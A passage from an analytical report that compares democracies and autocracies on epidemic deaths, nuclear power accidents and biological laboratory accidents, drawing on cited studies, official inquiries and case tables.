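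| Held constant | Fewer deaths, full democracy against full autocracy | Epidemics in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Population and region | 86% | 1,235 |
| The same, plus urbanisation | 70% | 1,221 |
| The same, plus public health spending | 49% | 782 |

McMann and Tisch prefer the second model, because higher public health spending may be part of democracies' advantage. The third model makes a narrower comparison, between countries with similar health spending, and its result is only marginally significant.

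No real country scores 0 or 1, so actual differences would be smaller. The second model implies about 47% fewer deaths at a score of 0.57, which the United States received for 2025, than at China's score of 0.04. Only 43 of the 1,221 observations in that model came from full democracies, so the estimate depends mostly on comparisons among autocracies and partly democratic states. Most countries also had too few epidemics for fixed effects, although the result held up in models that partly imitate them.

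Fair elections and legislative and judicial checks on the executive were each associated with fewer deaths. Freedom of expression had no detectable effect, which doesn't fit Sen's argument that a free press helps prevent famine. McMann and Tisch had predicted this, because people can use free speech to spread misinformation or oppose health measures. But a free press may also save lives while causing more deaths to be reported, and the two effects could cancel out in the data.

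Reporting bias could distort the main result in either direction. If autocracies understate deaths, the true advantage of democracies is larger than 70%. If autocracies hide small epidemics completely, the advantage is smaller, because the epidemics they do report are deadlier on average. For example, suppose two countries each have eight epidemics that kill 10 people and two that kill 200. One country reports them all and averages 48 deaths per epidemic. The other hides six of the small ones, so it reports only four epidemics but averages 105 deaths.

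McMann and Tisch report from their earlier research that countries responded quickly to COVID-19 whatever their political institutions, apart from seven that had outbreaks in the first months. Most democratic constitutions grant the executive emergency powers, which may explain why veto points made so little difference. Early studies found more COVID-19 deaths in democracies, but later ones found no association between democracy and deaths. McMann and Tisch think the early pattern reflected where the virus spread first and differences in reporting.

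Their explanation for the democratic advantage also limits how far that advantage applies to technology. They argue that democracies do well against epidemics because an epidemic is an emergency in which executives must act fast for the public good. They contrast epidemics with economic inequality, a chronic problem that requires legislation and on which democracies do no better than other regimes. Containing a chemical leak or evacuating a town resembles responding to an epidemic, but preventing the leak takes years of inspection and maintenance, which is more like addressing a chronic problem.

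### The democratic favor channel

A more general objection is that democracies may do better because powerful democracies treat them better. Park (2024), in *Democratic Favor Channel*, points out that Western governments and the United Nations often impose sanctions on autocracies, and that Western countries are more willing to cooperate militarily with democracies. Researchers who ignore this may credit elections and courts with benefits that come from foreign policy.

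Park tested the idea on economic growth, starting from the model in a well-known 2019 study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which estimated that democratisation raises GDP per person by about 20% in the long run. Park found that democracies were about 6 percentage points less likely than other countries to be under American sanctions in a given year, and about 3 points less likely to be fighting the West. When Park added sanctions and military relations to the growth model, most of democracy's positive effects became insignificant or negative. The effect was also weak or negative before 1991, when promoting democracy was a less common reason for sanctions. *Propping Up Democracy* (Park 2024, revised 2026) adds that democracy was associated with lower productivity once the model included sanctions.

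Democracy may still have an effect despite these results. In the Cato Institute's *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth*, a short summary of the research, Park accepts that democracy did cause growth, but through favourable treatment by other countries. That foreign help is relevant to whether a country would be safer as a democracy, but not to whether elections and courts themselves make countries safer. Sanctions also often follow wars or repression, which themselves damage an economy. Controlling for sanctions may therefore leave some of the harm that autocratic governments cause out of the estimate.

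*Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (Fan, 2025) partly answers Park. The study used a language model to compile 373,020 diplomatic, economic and military events from 1960 to 2024, and used them to score each country's relations with 24 major nations. Countries had closer relations with the West after democratising, as Park's argument would suggest. Controlling for these relations reduced democracy's estimated effect on growth, mostly in the short and medium term, but the long-run benefit remained.

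Neither economist studied disasters. Favourable treatment by other countries could make a country safer by making it richer, but most of the disaster studies already control for income or something related to it. Foreign treatment could also affect safety in other ways, such as through sanctions that block spare parts for aircraft, or foreign experts who advise on safety. None of the disaster studies appears to control for these, so some of democracy's apparent benefit in natural disasters and epidemics could come from how other countries treat democracies.

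### Rare, extreme accidents

The studies of technological disasters mostly cover ordinary ones, because each event counts once and small disasters greatly outnumber catastrophes. A country could improve its record by halving its transport accidents, even if its risk of a nuclear meltdown doubled.

Larger samples of countries would not solve this, because catastrophes are too rare. Suppose democracies and autocracies use a technology equally, democracies are half as likely to have a catastrophe, and ten catastrophes occur. A standard significance test would detect the difference only if at most one of the ten happened in a democracy, and the chance of that is about 10%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require roughly 70 catastrophes. McMann and Tisch had a similar problem when they limited their data to epidemics that killed at least 100 people, which left only six observations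 from democracies.

Ordinary accidents could still help predict catastrophes if the two share causes. Corruption is a plausible shared cause, since an official who takes bribes to ignore worn brakes might also ignore a corroded pressure vessel. Other catastrophes come from a design flaw that causes no trouble for decades, and a country's record of bus crashes and factory fires is little help in predicting those.

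The studies also lack a good measure of exposure. They control for population, income or industry's share of the economy, but not for how many reactors, chemical plants or high-security laboratories a country has. Researchers can largely correct for this by using records for a single technology, at least where they know how many facilities each country operates.

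## What do nuclear power accidents show?

Nuclear accidents are easier to compare across countries than disasters in general, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes data on every country's reactors. Democracies have had more of the costliest accidents than autocracies, but they have also operated most of the reactors, and the difference in accident rates is small enough to be due to chance. The two worst accidents happened in the Soviet Union, an autocracy, and in Japan, a democracy, and official inquiries found a weak regulator in both. The democracies disclosed their accidents sooner, however.

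### The costliest accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured each nuclear accident by its cost in dollars to compare very different events. The cost includes destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. Their summary paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), describes 216 events from 1952 to 2014, of which 104 cost at least $20 million. The dataset covers fuel plants and waste storage sites as well as reactors.

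The researchers compiled their own list of events because the official one is incomplete. Only about half of the events in their dataset have a score on the IAEA's severity scale, which runs from 1 to 7. French operators alone report about 12,000 events a year and class 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, but almost none of these appear in the IAEA's database.

The new list still depends on disclosure because it relies on published sources, such as company filings and newspapers. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) say in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that researchers consider the list comprehensive for democracies but not for other countries.

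*Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016) lists the 15 costliest events. Eleven happened in democracies: five in Britain, three in the United States, two in Japan and one in Canada. Three happened in the Soviet Union and one in communist Czechoslovakia. The table compares these totals with 1985 reactor numbers from Makarin and colleagues.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
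|---|---|---|
| Events among the 15 costliest | 11 | 4 |
| Total cost of these events | $205 billion | $266 billion |
| Reactors operating in 1985 | 294 | 69 |
| Events per 100 reactors | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| The same, without Sellafield | 2.4 | 5.8 |

Democracies had almost three times as many of these events, but about a third fewer per reactor. Four of the British events happened at Sellafield, which also reprocessed fuel and served the weapons programme, so its number of power reactors is a poor measure of its exposure to accidents. Excluding Sellafield lowers the democracies' rate per reactor further.

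Neither difference is convincing. If the two groups had the same rate of events per reactor, autocracies would have at least four of the 15 events by chance about 31% of the time, and at least four of the 11 outside Sellafield about 14% of the time. The reactor count is also for a single year, while the events run from 1967 to 2011.

The comparison by cost depends almost entirely on Chernobyl. Its cost is $259 billion in the published list but $32 billion in an earlier draft of the study, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015). With the lower figure, the autocracies' total would fall to about $39 billion, less than a fifth of the democracies' total.

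### Accidents per reactor-year

The 2015 draft also gives rates by region for 1980 to 2014, counting events that cost at least $20 million.

| Region | Events | Reactor-years | Events per 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 31 | 4,212 | 7.4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1,154 | 4.3 |
| Asia | 13 | 3,713 | 3.5 |
| Western Europe | 12 | 4,813 | 2.5 |

The largest gap is between North America and Western Europe, and nearly all the reactors in both regions were in democracies throughout the period. Eastern Europe falls between them. Region is a rough substitute for regime type, because much of Eastern Europe democratised after 1989 and Asia combines Japan and India with China.

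The Eastern European rate could also be too high or too low. It is based on 1,154 reactor-years, or an average of 33 reactors, which is how many Russia alone has today, so the draft may have counted some of the region's reactors elsewhere. With an average of 55 reactors, the rate would be about 2.6, close to Western Europe's. But Soviet-bloc governments probably hid some events, which would make the rate too low. If the draft's reactor-years are correct, Eastern Europe was more dangerous than North America provided that the share of events it disclosed was less than 59% of the share North America disclosed.

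Location is another confounder. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) attributes about 95% of the risk to exogenous factors, meaning causes outside the system. A country on an earthquake-prone coast needs better protection than an inland country to achieve the same accident rate.

### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted, but the containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material.

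On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a test at low power. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which the nuclear reaction could speed up as the cooling water boiled. Its control rods could also briefly speed up the reaction when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down. Explosions destroyed the building, and the reactor released radioactive material for about nine days.

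On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

Each accident led to an official inquiry. President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission, which reported on Three Mile Island in October 1979. An IAEA advisory group published INSAG-7 on Chernobyl in 1992 to correct its own 1986 report. The earlier report had relied on the Soviet account and mostly blamed the operators. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which reported on Fukushima in July 2012.

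| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known warning | Similar valve failure in Ohio in 1977 | Control-rod fault seen in Lithuania in 1983 | Company and regulator knew by 2006 that a tsunami could cut all power |
| Regulator | Separate agency since 1975, but still influenced by its promotional past | Unable to resist pressure for production | Part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power |
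| Time to public disclosure | About 4.5 hours | 36 hours for local residents, over two days for the wider public | About 4 hours for the emergency, two months for the operator to confirm a meltdown |
| Reform afterwards | Better training and emergency instructions, and a new industry inspection body | Changes to other RBMK reactors, and a treaty on reporting accidents | A separate regulator and stricter standards |

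The warnings were fairly specific. After the Ohio incident, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island. The Soviet design organisation told other plants about the control-rod fault and said it would change the design. It had not done so by 1986, and the operating instructions left out the precautions it had recommended. In Japan, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The reactors stood about 10 metres above sea level, but TEPCO asked for further study instead of building defences.

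The two countries differed more in how they disclosed the accidents. A local radio station reported the trouble at Three Mile Island the same morning, although the plant's operator at first played down its seriousness. Makarin and colleagues recount that the Soviet government told residents near Chernobyl nothing for 36 hours. It acknowledged the accident publicly on 28 April, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. According to GZERO Media (2026), the cover-up destroyed public faith in glasnost, the government's policy of greater openness.

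Japan announced a nuclear emergency within hours but was much slower to explain how serious it was. The parliamentary commission found that only about 20% of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the government ordered the first evacuation that evening. Although TEPCO could not hide the accident, it could hide how bad it was. The company did not confirm a meltdown until May, and in 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word.

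All three accidents led to reforms. Wheatley and colleagues found that costly events became less frequent after Chernobyl. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of events over $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the most extreme accidents became costlier. The evidence on extreme accidents comes from very few events, chiefly Chernobyl and Fukushima. Still, these findings suggest that reforms prompted by one accident may reduce ordinary failures without preventing another catastrophe.

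### Did Soviet secrecy cause Chernobyl?

The Soviet system probably contributed to the Chernobyl accident. The decision to leave the reactor's faults in place and keep operators uninformed was political, even if the faults themselves were technical. Secrecy kept the operators from learning that their emergency shutdown could make the reaction stronger. They were also not properly told about a partly similar accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975. Central planning rewarded plants for producing electricity, and INSAG-7 concluded that the regulator could not counter this pressure. No independent newspaper or opposition party could take up the engineers' concerns.

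Japan had a similar failure without Soviet institutions. Its parliamentary commission called Fukushima a man-made disaster and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator had become captive to the industry, which knew more about the plants and used that knowledge to delay new rules. In 1993, for example, officials considering whether to require plants to prepare for a long loss of power asked the operators to help write the justification for not requiring it.

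The free press and courts had opportunities to expose this relationship. In 2002 TEPCO admitted falsifying safety records. The government had taken two years to act on a whistleblower's report and had given the whistleblower's name to the company. The scandal forced TEPCO to shut its reactors for inspection, but the regulator remained for another decade inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

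Fukushima shows that elections and a free press are not enough to prevent a nuclear accident. The Soviet system may still explain Chernobyl, since different causes can produce similar accidents. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) observes that the public came to associate both accidents with corruption, a lack of transparency and decisions made by too few people. But the people running the Chernobyl reactor did not know about the danger, whereas in Japan both TEPCO, the plant's operator, and its regulator knew and failed to act. More openness would therefore have helped more at Chernobyl, while Japan needed a regulator independent enough to overrule TEPCO.

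Democracies also differ in how easily outsiders can challenge such arrangements. One party governed Japan for most of the years from 1955 to 2009. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) cites earlier research that attributes the fiercer political contest over nuclear power in the United States to the country's many veto points, including state and local governments.

### Did tighter American regulation improve safety?

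In the United States, too, a small group controlled nuclear policy until the 1970s. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and worked closely with electricity companies and a friendly congressional committee. Environmental groups, courts and state governments then broke up this arrangement. A 1971 court ruling about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland required the Commission to carry out its own environmental assessments. In 1975 a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over safety regulation, but in 1979 the Kemeny Commission still found traces of the old promotional attitude.

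Reviews for operating licences took an average of 21 months for reactors licensed before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for applications made after it. Benson asked whether the longer reviews led to safer plants.

The study used the reports that American operators must file after problems such as unplanned shutdowns or safety system failures. It covers 115 reactors from 1984, when the NRC standardised the reporting rules, to 2020. Benson compared reactors in the same year, controlling for their age, size and ownership, their builders' experience, and state politics. A 1% longer review for an operating licence was associated with about 0.4% fewer reports per month. At that rate, a reactor whose review took 82 months would have 42% fewer reports than one whose review took 21.

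Benson does not claim to have shown that the longer reviews caused the improvement. Companies that cooperated more with regulators could have had both slower reviews and better-run plants. The reports also mostly cover minor events, so we cannot tell from them whether a meltdown became less likely. But the result persisted under several other specifications, with estimates between 0.27% and 0.51%.

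Results differed by type of scrutiny. Longer reviews for construction permits had no detectable relationship with safety, perhaps because companies often hadn't finished the design at that stage. Reviews took longer when state governments participated in licensing, but the plants didn't have fewer incidents. Benson suspects that states often objected to a plant's location rather than its design, especially where evacuation would be difficult. Detailed technical review therefore looks more useful than opposition in general, although states may have intervened more against plants that were riskier to begin with.

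### How Chernobyl affected nuclear power in democracies

Makarin and colleagues studied how public pressure affected the construction of new nuclear plants. They treat Chernobyl as a natural experiment because the explosion in the Soviet Union changed public opinion in other countries but was not caused by those countries' energy policies.

The study compared the growth in operating reactors in 34 countries before and after the accident. Fifteen counted as democracies because they scored at least 8 on the Polity scale in 1985. The table shows the change in the number of reactors that the average country added each year.

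| Adjustment | Democracies | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between countries only | −0.70 | +0.01 |
| The same, plus GDP per person | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| The same, plus each country's own trend instead of GDP | −1.01 | −0.30 |

The slowdown was much larger in democracies. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), attributes it to longer construction delays and finds that it was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves.

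This fits the researchers' explanation that fossil fuel interests used public fear to weaken a competitor. In the United States, fossil fuel companies' campaign donations rose by about 40% relative to other companies' in the election cycle when the accident happened. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl, especially on close votes. Newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions made more anti-nuclear speeches but did not speak more about health or clean air, so general concern for public safety is an unlikely explanation.

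The evidence that interest groups exploited Chernobyl is stronger than the evidence that the accident caused the whole slowdown. The cross-country comparison cannot separate the accident's effects from those of other changes in the same years. Benson notes that by the 1980s nobody was proposing new American plants, and companies were abandoning unfinished ones because of high interest rates, lower demand forecasts and cost overruns. Since reactors take years to build, American growth would have slowed in the late 1980s even without Chernobyl. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also calls the accident only one factor.

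Another problem is that the study counts South Korea and Taiwan as non-democracies for the entire period because of their 1985 scores, although both later democratised. Some of the continued building that it attributes to non-democracies therefore happened under elected governments.

### Older reactors and dirtier air

With fewer new plants, democracies kept old ones running. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl the average reactor in a democracy became 3.75 years older relative to reactors in other countries. They then used Wheatley and colleagues' data to estimate how accident risk depends on a reactor's age and generation. Predicted risk in democracies rose by 0.053 relative to other countries, about 27% of the sample average.

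This is a prediction based on age and generation, not a count of additional accidents. It also ignores design differences within a generation, so it treats an RBMK like a Western reactor of the same age. Age matters less if operators replace worn parts and regulators enforce higher standards. Benson found that the typical American reactor filed 97% fewer incident reports in 2020 than in 1984, even though it was 36 years older. Reactor age is still relevant because the average reactor worldwide was 33 years old in August 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*.

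The larger estimated harm comes from air pollution. Using satellite data, Makarin and colleagues found that the air in the nearest city became cleaner after a nuclear plant opened. They estimated that this saved 816,058 years of life per plant. They also multiplied 0.301 fewer reactors per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years to estimate that Chernobyl reduced the number of reactors worldwide by 389. Together, these figures imply a loss of 318 million life-years, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

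The researchers warn against taking this number literally. Their pollution data begin only in 2001, and the calculation assumes that the plants that were never built would have been near populations at least as large as those near existing plants. It also attributes the entire slowdown to Chernobyl. Finally, it appears to multiply a benefit per plant by a number of reactors, which would make the total too high because many plants have several reactors.

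Even a tenth of the estimate, about 32 million life-years, would be important. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, projected that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. If each lost 40 years of life, the total would be 160,000 life-years, about half a percent of the reduced estimate.

Public pressure can therefore lower one risk while raising another. Suppose protesters stop a country from replacing ten old reactors with ten new ones, so the government keeps the old ones running for another 20 years. Makarin and colleagues cite engineering estimates of 1,000 core-damage accidents per 100 million reactor-years for older designs and at most 60 for newer ones. At those rates, the chance of such an accident over the 20 years would be about 0.2% with the old reactors and at most 0.012% with the new ones. Wheatley and colleagues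 think estimates of this kind are far too low, but the old reactors could still be the more dangerous choice. If the government closed the old reactors without building new ones, the nuclear risk would disappear, but more people might die from coal smoke.

Public pressure seems most likely to improve safety when it leads regulators to examine how plants operate, as in Benson's study. When it only stops new construction, the result depends on what supplies the electricity instead.

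### China and the United States today

China had 58 reactors in operation and 39 under construction on 1 January 2026, according to *Present Status of Nuclear Power Plants in the World* (2026) by JAIF, a Japanese industry body. The United States had 94 in operation. Fast construction is not limited to autocracies. IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* reports that South Korea, a democracy, builds reactors in series, as China and Russia do.

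China's regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, belongs to the environment ministry, so it is more separate from the officials who promote nuclear power than Japan's regulator was before 2011. But the Communist Party controls both the regulator and the state companies that own the plants, so the regulator's independence depends on the leadership's support. That support can produce quick action. Within a week of the Fukushima accident, the Chinese government suspended approvals for new plants and ordered safety checks on existing ones.

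China's record on disclosure is weaker. In June 2021 CNN reported that a French company involved in the Taishan plant in southern China had warned the American government of a possible radiation threat. Chinese regulators said publicly only after this report that about five fuel rods had been damaged. They said there had been no leak outside the plant. The operator shut the reactor down at the end of July, and EDF, the French part-owner, said it would have shut down a reactor in France sooner. The damage seems to have been minor, but the public learned of it through foreign companies and journalists.

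China's lack of a major accident is only weak evidence of safety. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that events costing over $20 million occur worldwide at a rate of about 0.003 per reactor-year. At that rate, China's 58 reactors would have an 18% chance of running for ten years (580 reactor-years) without one. Meltdowns are much rarer, so their absence is even weaker evidence. China's newer reactors should also give it a safety advantage that has little to do with its regulator.

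The United States has recently moved to loosen nuclear regulation. In an executive order on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. He also asked the agency to reconsider the assumption that even very small doses of radiation are harmful. Congress had already passed a law in 2024 to speed up licensing.

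In the 1970s, courts and Congress helped separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but Trump was able to weaken that separation without a new law. Within weeks of the order, he fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chair, without cause, as Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* recounts. The essay also cites ProPublica's report that a member of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, told others to assume that the NRC would do whatever they told it to.

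It is too early to see any effect on accidents, because new reactors take years to build. Benson's results suggest that shorter reviews could lead to more incidents, but they come from older plants that needed one permit to build and another to operate. Companies can now apply for a single combined licence for a new plant. Benson suggests that scrutiny before construction may matter more for these plants than it did in the 1970s, and the 18-month deadline shortens this stage.

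## What do accidents at biological laboratories show?

The best-documented accidents at biological laboratories have much the same causes in democracies and autocracies. Democracies have usually told the public more, but Singapore, an autocracy, was open about its accident, and Britain held back an official report for 19 months. Nobody can compare accident rates properly, because these accidents are easy to hide and most countries do not publish how many laboratories they have.

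Laboratories that handle pathogens work at one of four biosafety levels, and "high containment" means the top two. Level 3 (BSL-3) is for pathogens that can cause serious disease when inhaled. Level 4 (BSL-4) is for lethal, contagious pathogens with few or no effective treatments, such as the Ebola virus. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* counted 51 BSL-4 laboratories in operation and 18 more under construction or planned. About three-quarters of those with a known location are in cities. There are several thousand BSL-3 laboratories, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, but there is no official worldwide figure.

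In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture inspect laboratories that hold "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, inspects British laboratories. In China, the national and provincial health and agriculture authorities share the task.

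### Seven accidents

| Accident | Cause | How officials found out | When the public found out | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1978 | Smallpox virus escaped from a university laboratory by an unknown route | A patient in hospital | Within days of the diagnosis | Two infected, one of whom died |
| Singapore, 2003 | Poor procedures contaminated a student's samples with SARS virus | A patient in hospital | Two weeks after the first symptoms | One infected |
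| Taipei, 2003 | A researcher cleaned up a spill without proper precautions | The researcher went to hospital | One week after the first symptoms | One infected |
| Beijing, 2004 | Staff took SARS virus out of a secure laboratory without making sure it was inactive | Patients in hospital | Four weeks after the first symptoms | Nine infected, one of whom died |
| Pirbright, England, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth virus probably leaked from old drains | A farmer reported sick cattle | The next day | Eight farms infected, about £147 million in costs |
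| Atlanta, 2014 | CDC staff sent live anthrax bacteria to less secure laboratories, believing them dead | Staff noticed bacteria growing | Six days after the discovery | Dozens possibly exposed, none ill |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | A vaccine plant used expired disinfectant, so its exhaust carried live *Brucella* bacteria | Students at a nearby institute became infected | Over three months after the leak ended | More than 6,000 positive tests by November 2020 |

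These cases are famous rather than representative, so the larger number of infections in China doesn't show that Chinese laboratories are more dangerous. Under both kinds of regime, the causes were poor maintenance or staff who skipped a step or did not check that it had worked. In every case except Atlanta, officials learned of the escape only because people or animals became infected. An escaped pathogen that caused an ordinary-looking fever might never be detected under either kind of regime.

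The three SARS accidents are the easiest to compare because they involved the same virus and happened within eight months. Singapore's government invited foreign experts to investigate and published their findings about two weeks after it announced the case. It passed a law on biological agents in 2005. In democratic Taiwan, the accident happened at a military medical institute with the highest level of containment. The researcher stayed at home with a fever for about six days before going to hospital.

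*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts four SARS infections from the Beijing laboratory, against one each in Singapore and Taiwan. Investigators found that two of the four, both staff members, had already caught the disease there in February. But the Chinese government told the public within days of identifying the first spring case, far sooner than in the original SARS epidemic, and worked with the World Health Organization (WHO) to trace the source. The head of China's disease control centre lost his post, and by November 2004 the government had issued comprehensive regulations for laboratories that handle pathogens.

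Those regulations were in force when the Lanzhou plant, which belonged to a state-owned company, used expired disinfectant. By the end of December 2019, officials had reported 181 infections at the nearby institute. The next major update came in September 2020, when the city's health commission announced 3,245 infections. The COVID-19 pandemic may explain some of the delay, but thousands of residents went most of a year without knowing how far the infection had spread. The authorities withdrew the plant's licences for the vaccine and punished eight people.

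### Why inspections failed in Birmingham

Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked one floor above the University of Birmingham's smallpox laboratory. She fell ill on 11 August 1978, and two doctors saw her at home before a hospital suspected smallpox on 24 August. She died on 11 September. In *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, Shooter (1980) had no doubt that the virus came from the laboratory, but could not establish whether it reached her through the air or by contact.

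The government had already tried to prevent this. In 1973, smallpox virus escaped from a London laboratory and two people died. An inquiry proposed a code of practice and a permanent group of experts, but the resulting approval system was voluntary. Officials had no list of laboratories that held dangerous pathogens, so they sent out a questionnaire. From the replies, they identified 115 establishments with pathogens in the most dangerous category, 19 of which had smallpox virus.

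An inspector visited the Birmingham laboratory in February 1976. It had no airlock, shower or changing facilities, but the inspector reported that its precautions appeared very thorough, and the government approved it. WHO inspectors visited in May 1978, three months before Parker fell ill. They relied partly on information from the laboratory's staff, and its head had said that smallpox work was falling when it had risen substantially.

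Once doctors recognised the disease, officials quickly traced, vaccinated and isolated Parker's contacts, and only her mother caught smallpox from her. This response is consistent with the evidence that democracies lose fewer people to epidemics, but the laboratory had still been unsafe.

The prosecution of the university both delayed and increased disclosure. The government received Shooter's report in December 1978 but did not publish it until July 1980, because the Health and Safety Executive was prosecuting the university. A trade union received an advance copy, with a letter reproduced in Hansard (1979), and the union's leader gave the report to the press. The court case brought out much more evidence, much of it disputing Shooter's account. The magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. In 1981, new regulations required laboratories to notify the authorities before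 working with the most dangerous pathogens.

### Regulators that own or fund laboratories

Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Laboratories have had similar conflicts of interest in both democracies and autocracies.

At Pirbright, a government-funded research institute shared its site with a private vaccine company. Britain's environment department licensed and inspected the site, but it was also one of the institute's main customers. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed work and had argued over who should pay. After the outbreak, the government moved inspections to the Health and Safety Executive.

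Because the CDC runs its own laboratories as well as regulating other organisations', the Department of Agriculture inspects the CDC's. Those inspections didn't prevent the 2014 accident. The CDC's director then closed two laboratories and temporarily stopped shipments of material from its high-containment laboratories, and Congress questioned him in public within five weeks of the accident's discovery. In Beijing, by contrast, the health ministry oversaw both laboratory safety and the institute where the SARS infections occurred.

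Regulators can therefore be independent or have conflicts of interest in both democracies and other states. The advantage of democracies is that outsiders can expose these conflicts. Published reviews described the department's conflicting roles at Pirbright, while investigations in Beijing and Lanzhou mostly blamed the institutions and officials directly involved.

### Records of laboratory infections

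*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 incidents from 2000 to 2021, involving 51 pathogens. Staff errors in following procedures accounted for 69% of the incidents, and eight incidents were fatal. These figures are more useful for understanding causes than for comparing countries. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, which compiles a separate dataset, notes that no existing list is complete, partly because published case studies depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* finds that the cause of a known infection often remains uncertain.

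Compulsory reporting produces much larger numbers. From 2004 to 2010, the CDC received 639 reports of possible releases of select agents, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, but nobody died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 people had approved access to these agents in 2010. If that was typical of the period, there was roughly one infection for every 6,800 worker-years.

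Canada has required laboratories to report exposures since 2015. Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues counted 40 incidents in 2022, or 3.8 per 100 licences, with two suspected infections (*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*, 2023). El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues describe nine incidents from 2016 to 2021 that made people ill (*Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, 2022).

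By these figures, the United States had about 58 reported releases for every infection, and Canada had 20 exposures for every suspected infection. A list of infections would therefore leave out nearly all of these incidents. China does not appear to publish a comparable series, so a simple count of reported incidents would make Canada look more dangerous than China because Canada records minor exposures.

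### Global BioLabs scores

The Global BioLabs project, which produced the King's College London report, scored 27 countries with BSL-4 laboratories or plans to build them. It awarded up to 20 points for biosafety (preventing accidents), 18 for biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse) and 10 for oversight of dual-use research (peaceful research that someone could misuse to cause harm).

By V-Dem's classification for 2022, 16 of these countries were democracies and 11 were autocracies. These are their average scores:

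| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety, out of 20 | 17.6 | 10.5 |
| Biosecurity, out of 18 | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| Dual-use research, out of 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Total, out of 48 | 32.6 | 18.8 |

The gap is large, but income may explain much of it. Among upper-middle-income countries, the two democracies (Brazil and South Africa) averaged 24.5 and the five autocracies averaged 23.4. Among high-income countries, democracies averaged 33.8 and autocracies 21.0, but there were only three autocracies: Singapore (31), Hungary (29) and Saudi Arabia (3). The remaining three autocracies (India, the Philippines and Côte d'Ivoire) were poorer than any of the democracies and scored 11 or less.

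China's total of 33 was higher than Germany's 32 and Switzerland's 24, but these totals are probably a poor measure of how safe their laboratories are. The project gave points only for national rules with legal force, so the scores leave out local rules and any stricter practices that laboratories adopt for themselves. King's College London warns that they also do not measure enforcement or compliance. China and Britain both scored 18 out of 20 for biosafety, despite the Lanzhou leak in China and the Pirbright leak in Britain.

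Dual-use oversight was weak almost everywhere. Canada scored 9 and was the only country with a specific law. The United States and Britain scored 5, and China and Spain scored 0. China's score seems too low, because its Biosecurity Law requires approval or registration for higher-risk biotechnology research.

The report also combined ratings of governance and stability, which had a correlation of 0.61 with the biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use total. The two therefore share about 37% of their variation. But the ratings mix democracy with corruption, competence and political violence, so the correlation can't show which of them matters.

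Whistleblower protection, one item in the score, follows regime type much more closely. Thirteen of the 16 democracies had laws that could protect laboratory staff who report a danger, compared with two of the 11 autocracies. This difference supports the prediction that democracies learn of hidden problems sooner, although the case of the TEPCO whistleblower in Japan shows that such protection can fail.

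A more recent comparison also found similar rules under different regimes. In February 2026, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared the biosafety rules and guidance of ten G20 members, including China, India, Britain and the European Union, with ten main features of the American system. Nine of the ten members had similar features, according to CIDRAP's *Biosafety guidance from 9 of 10 selected G20 countries*. GAO did not assess enforcement either.

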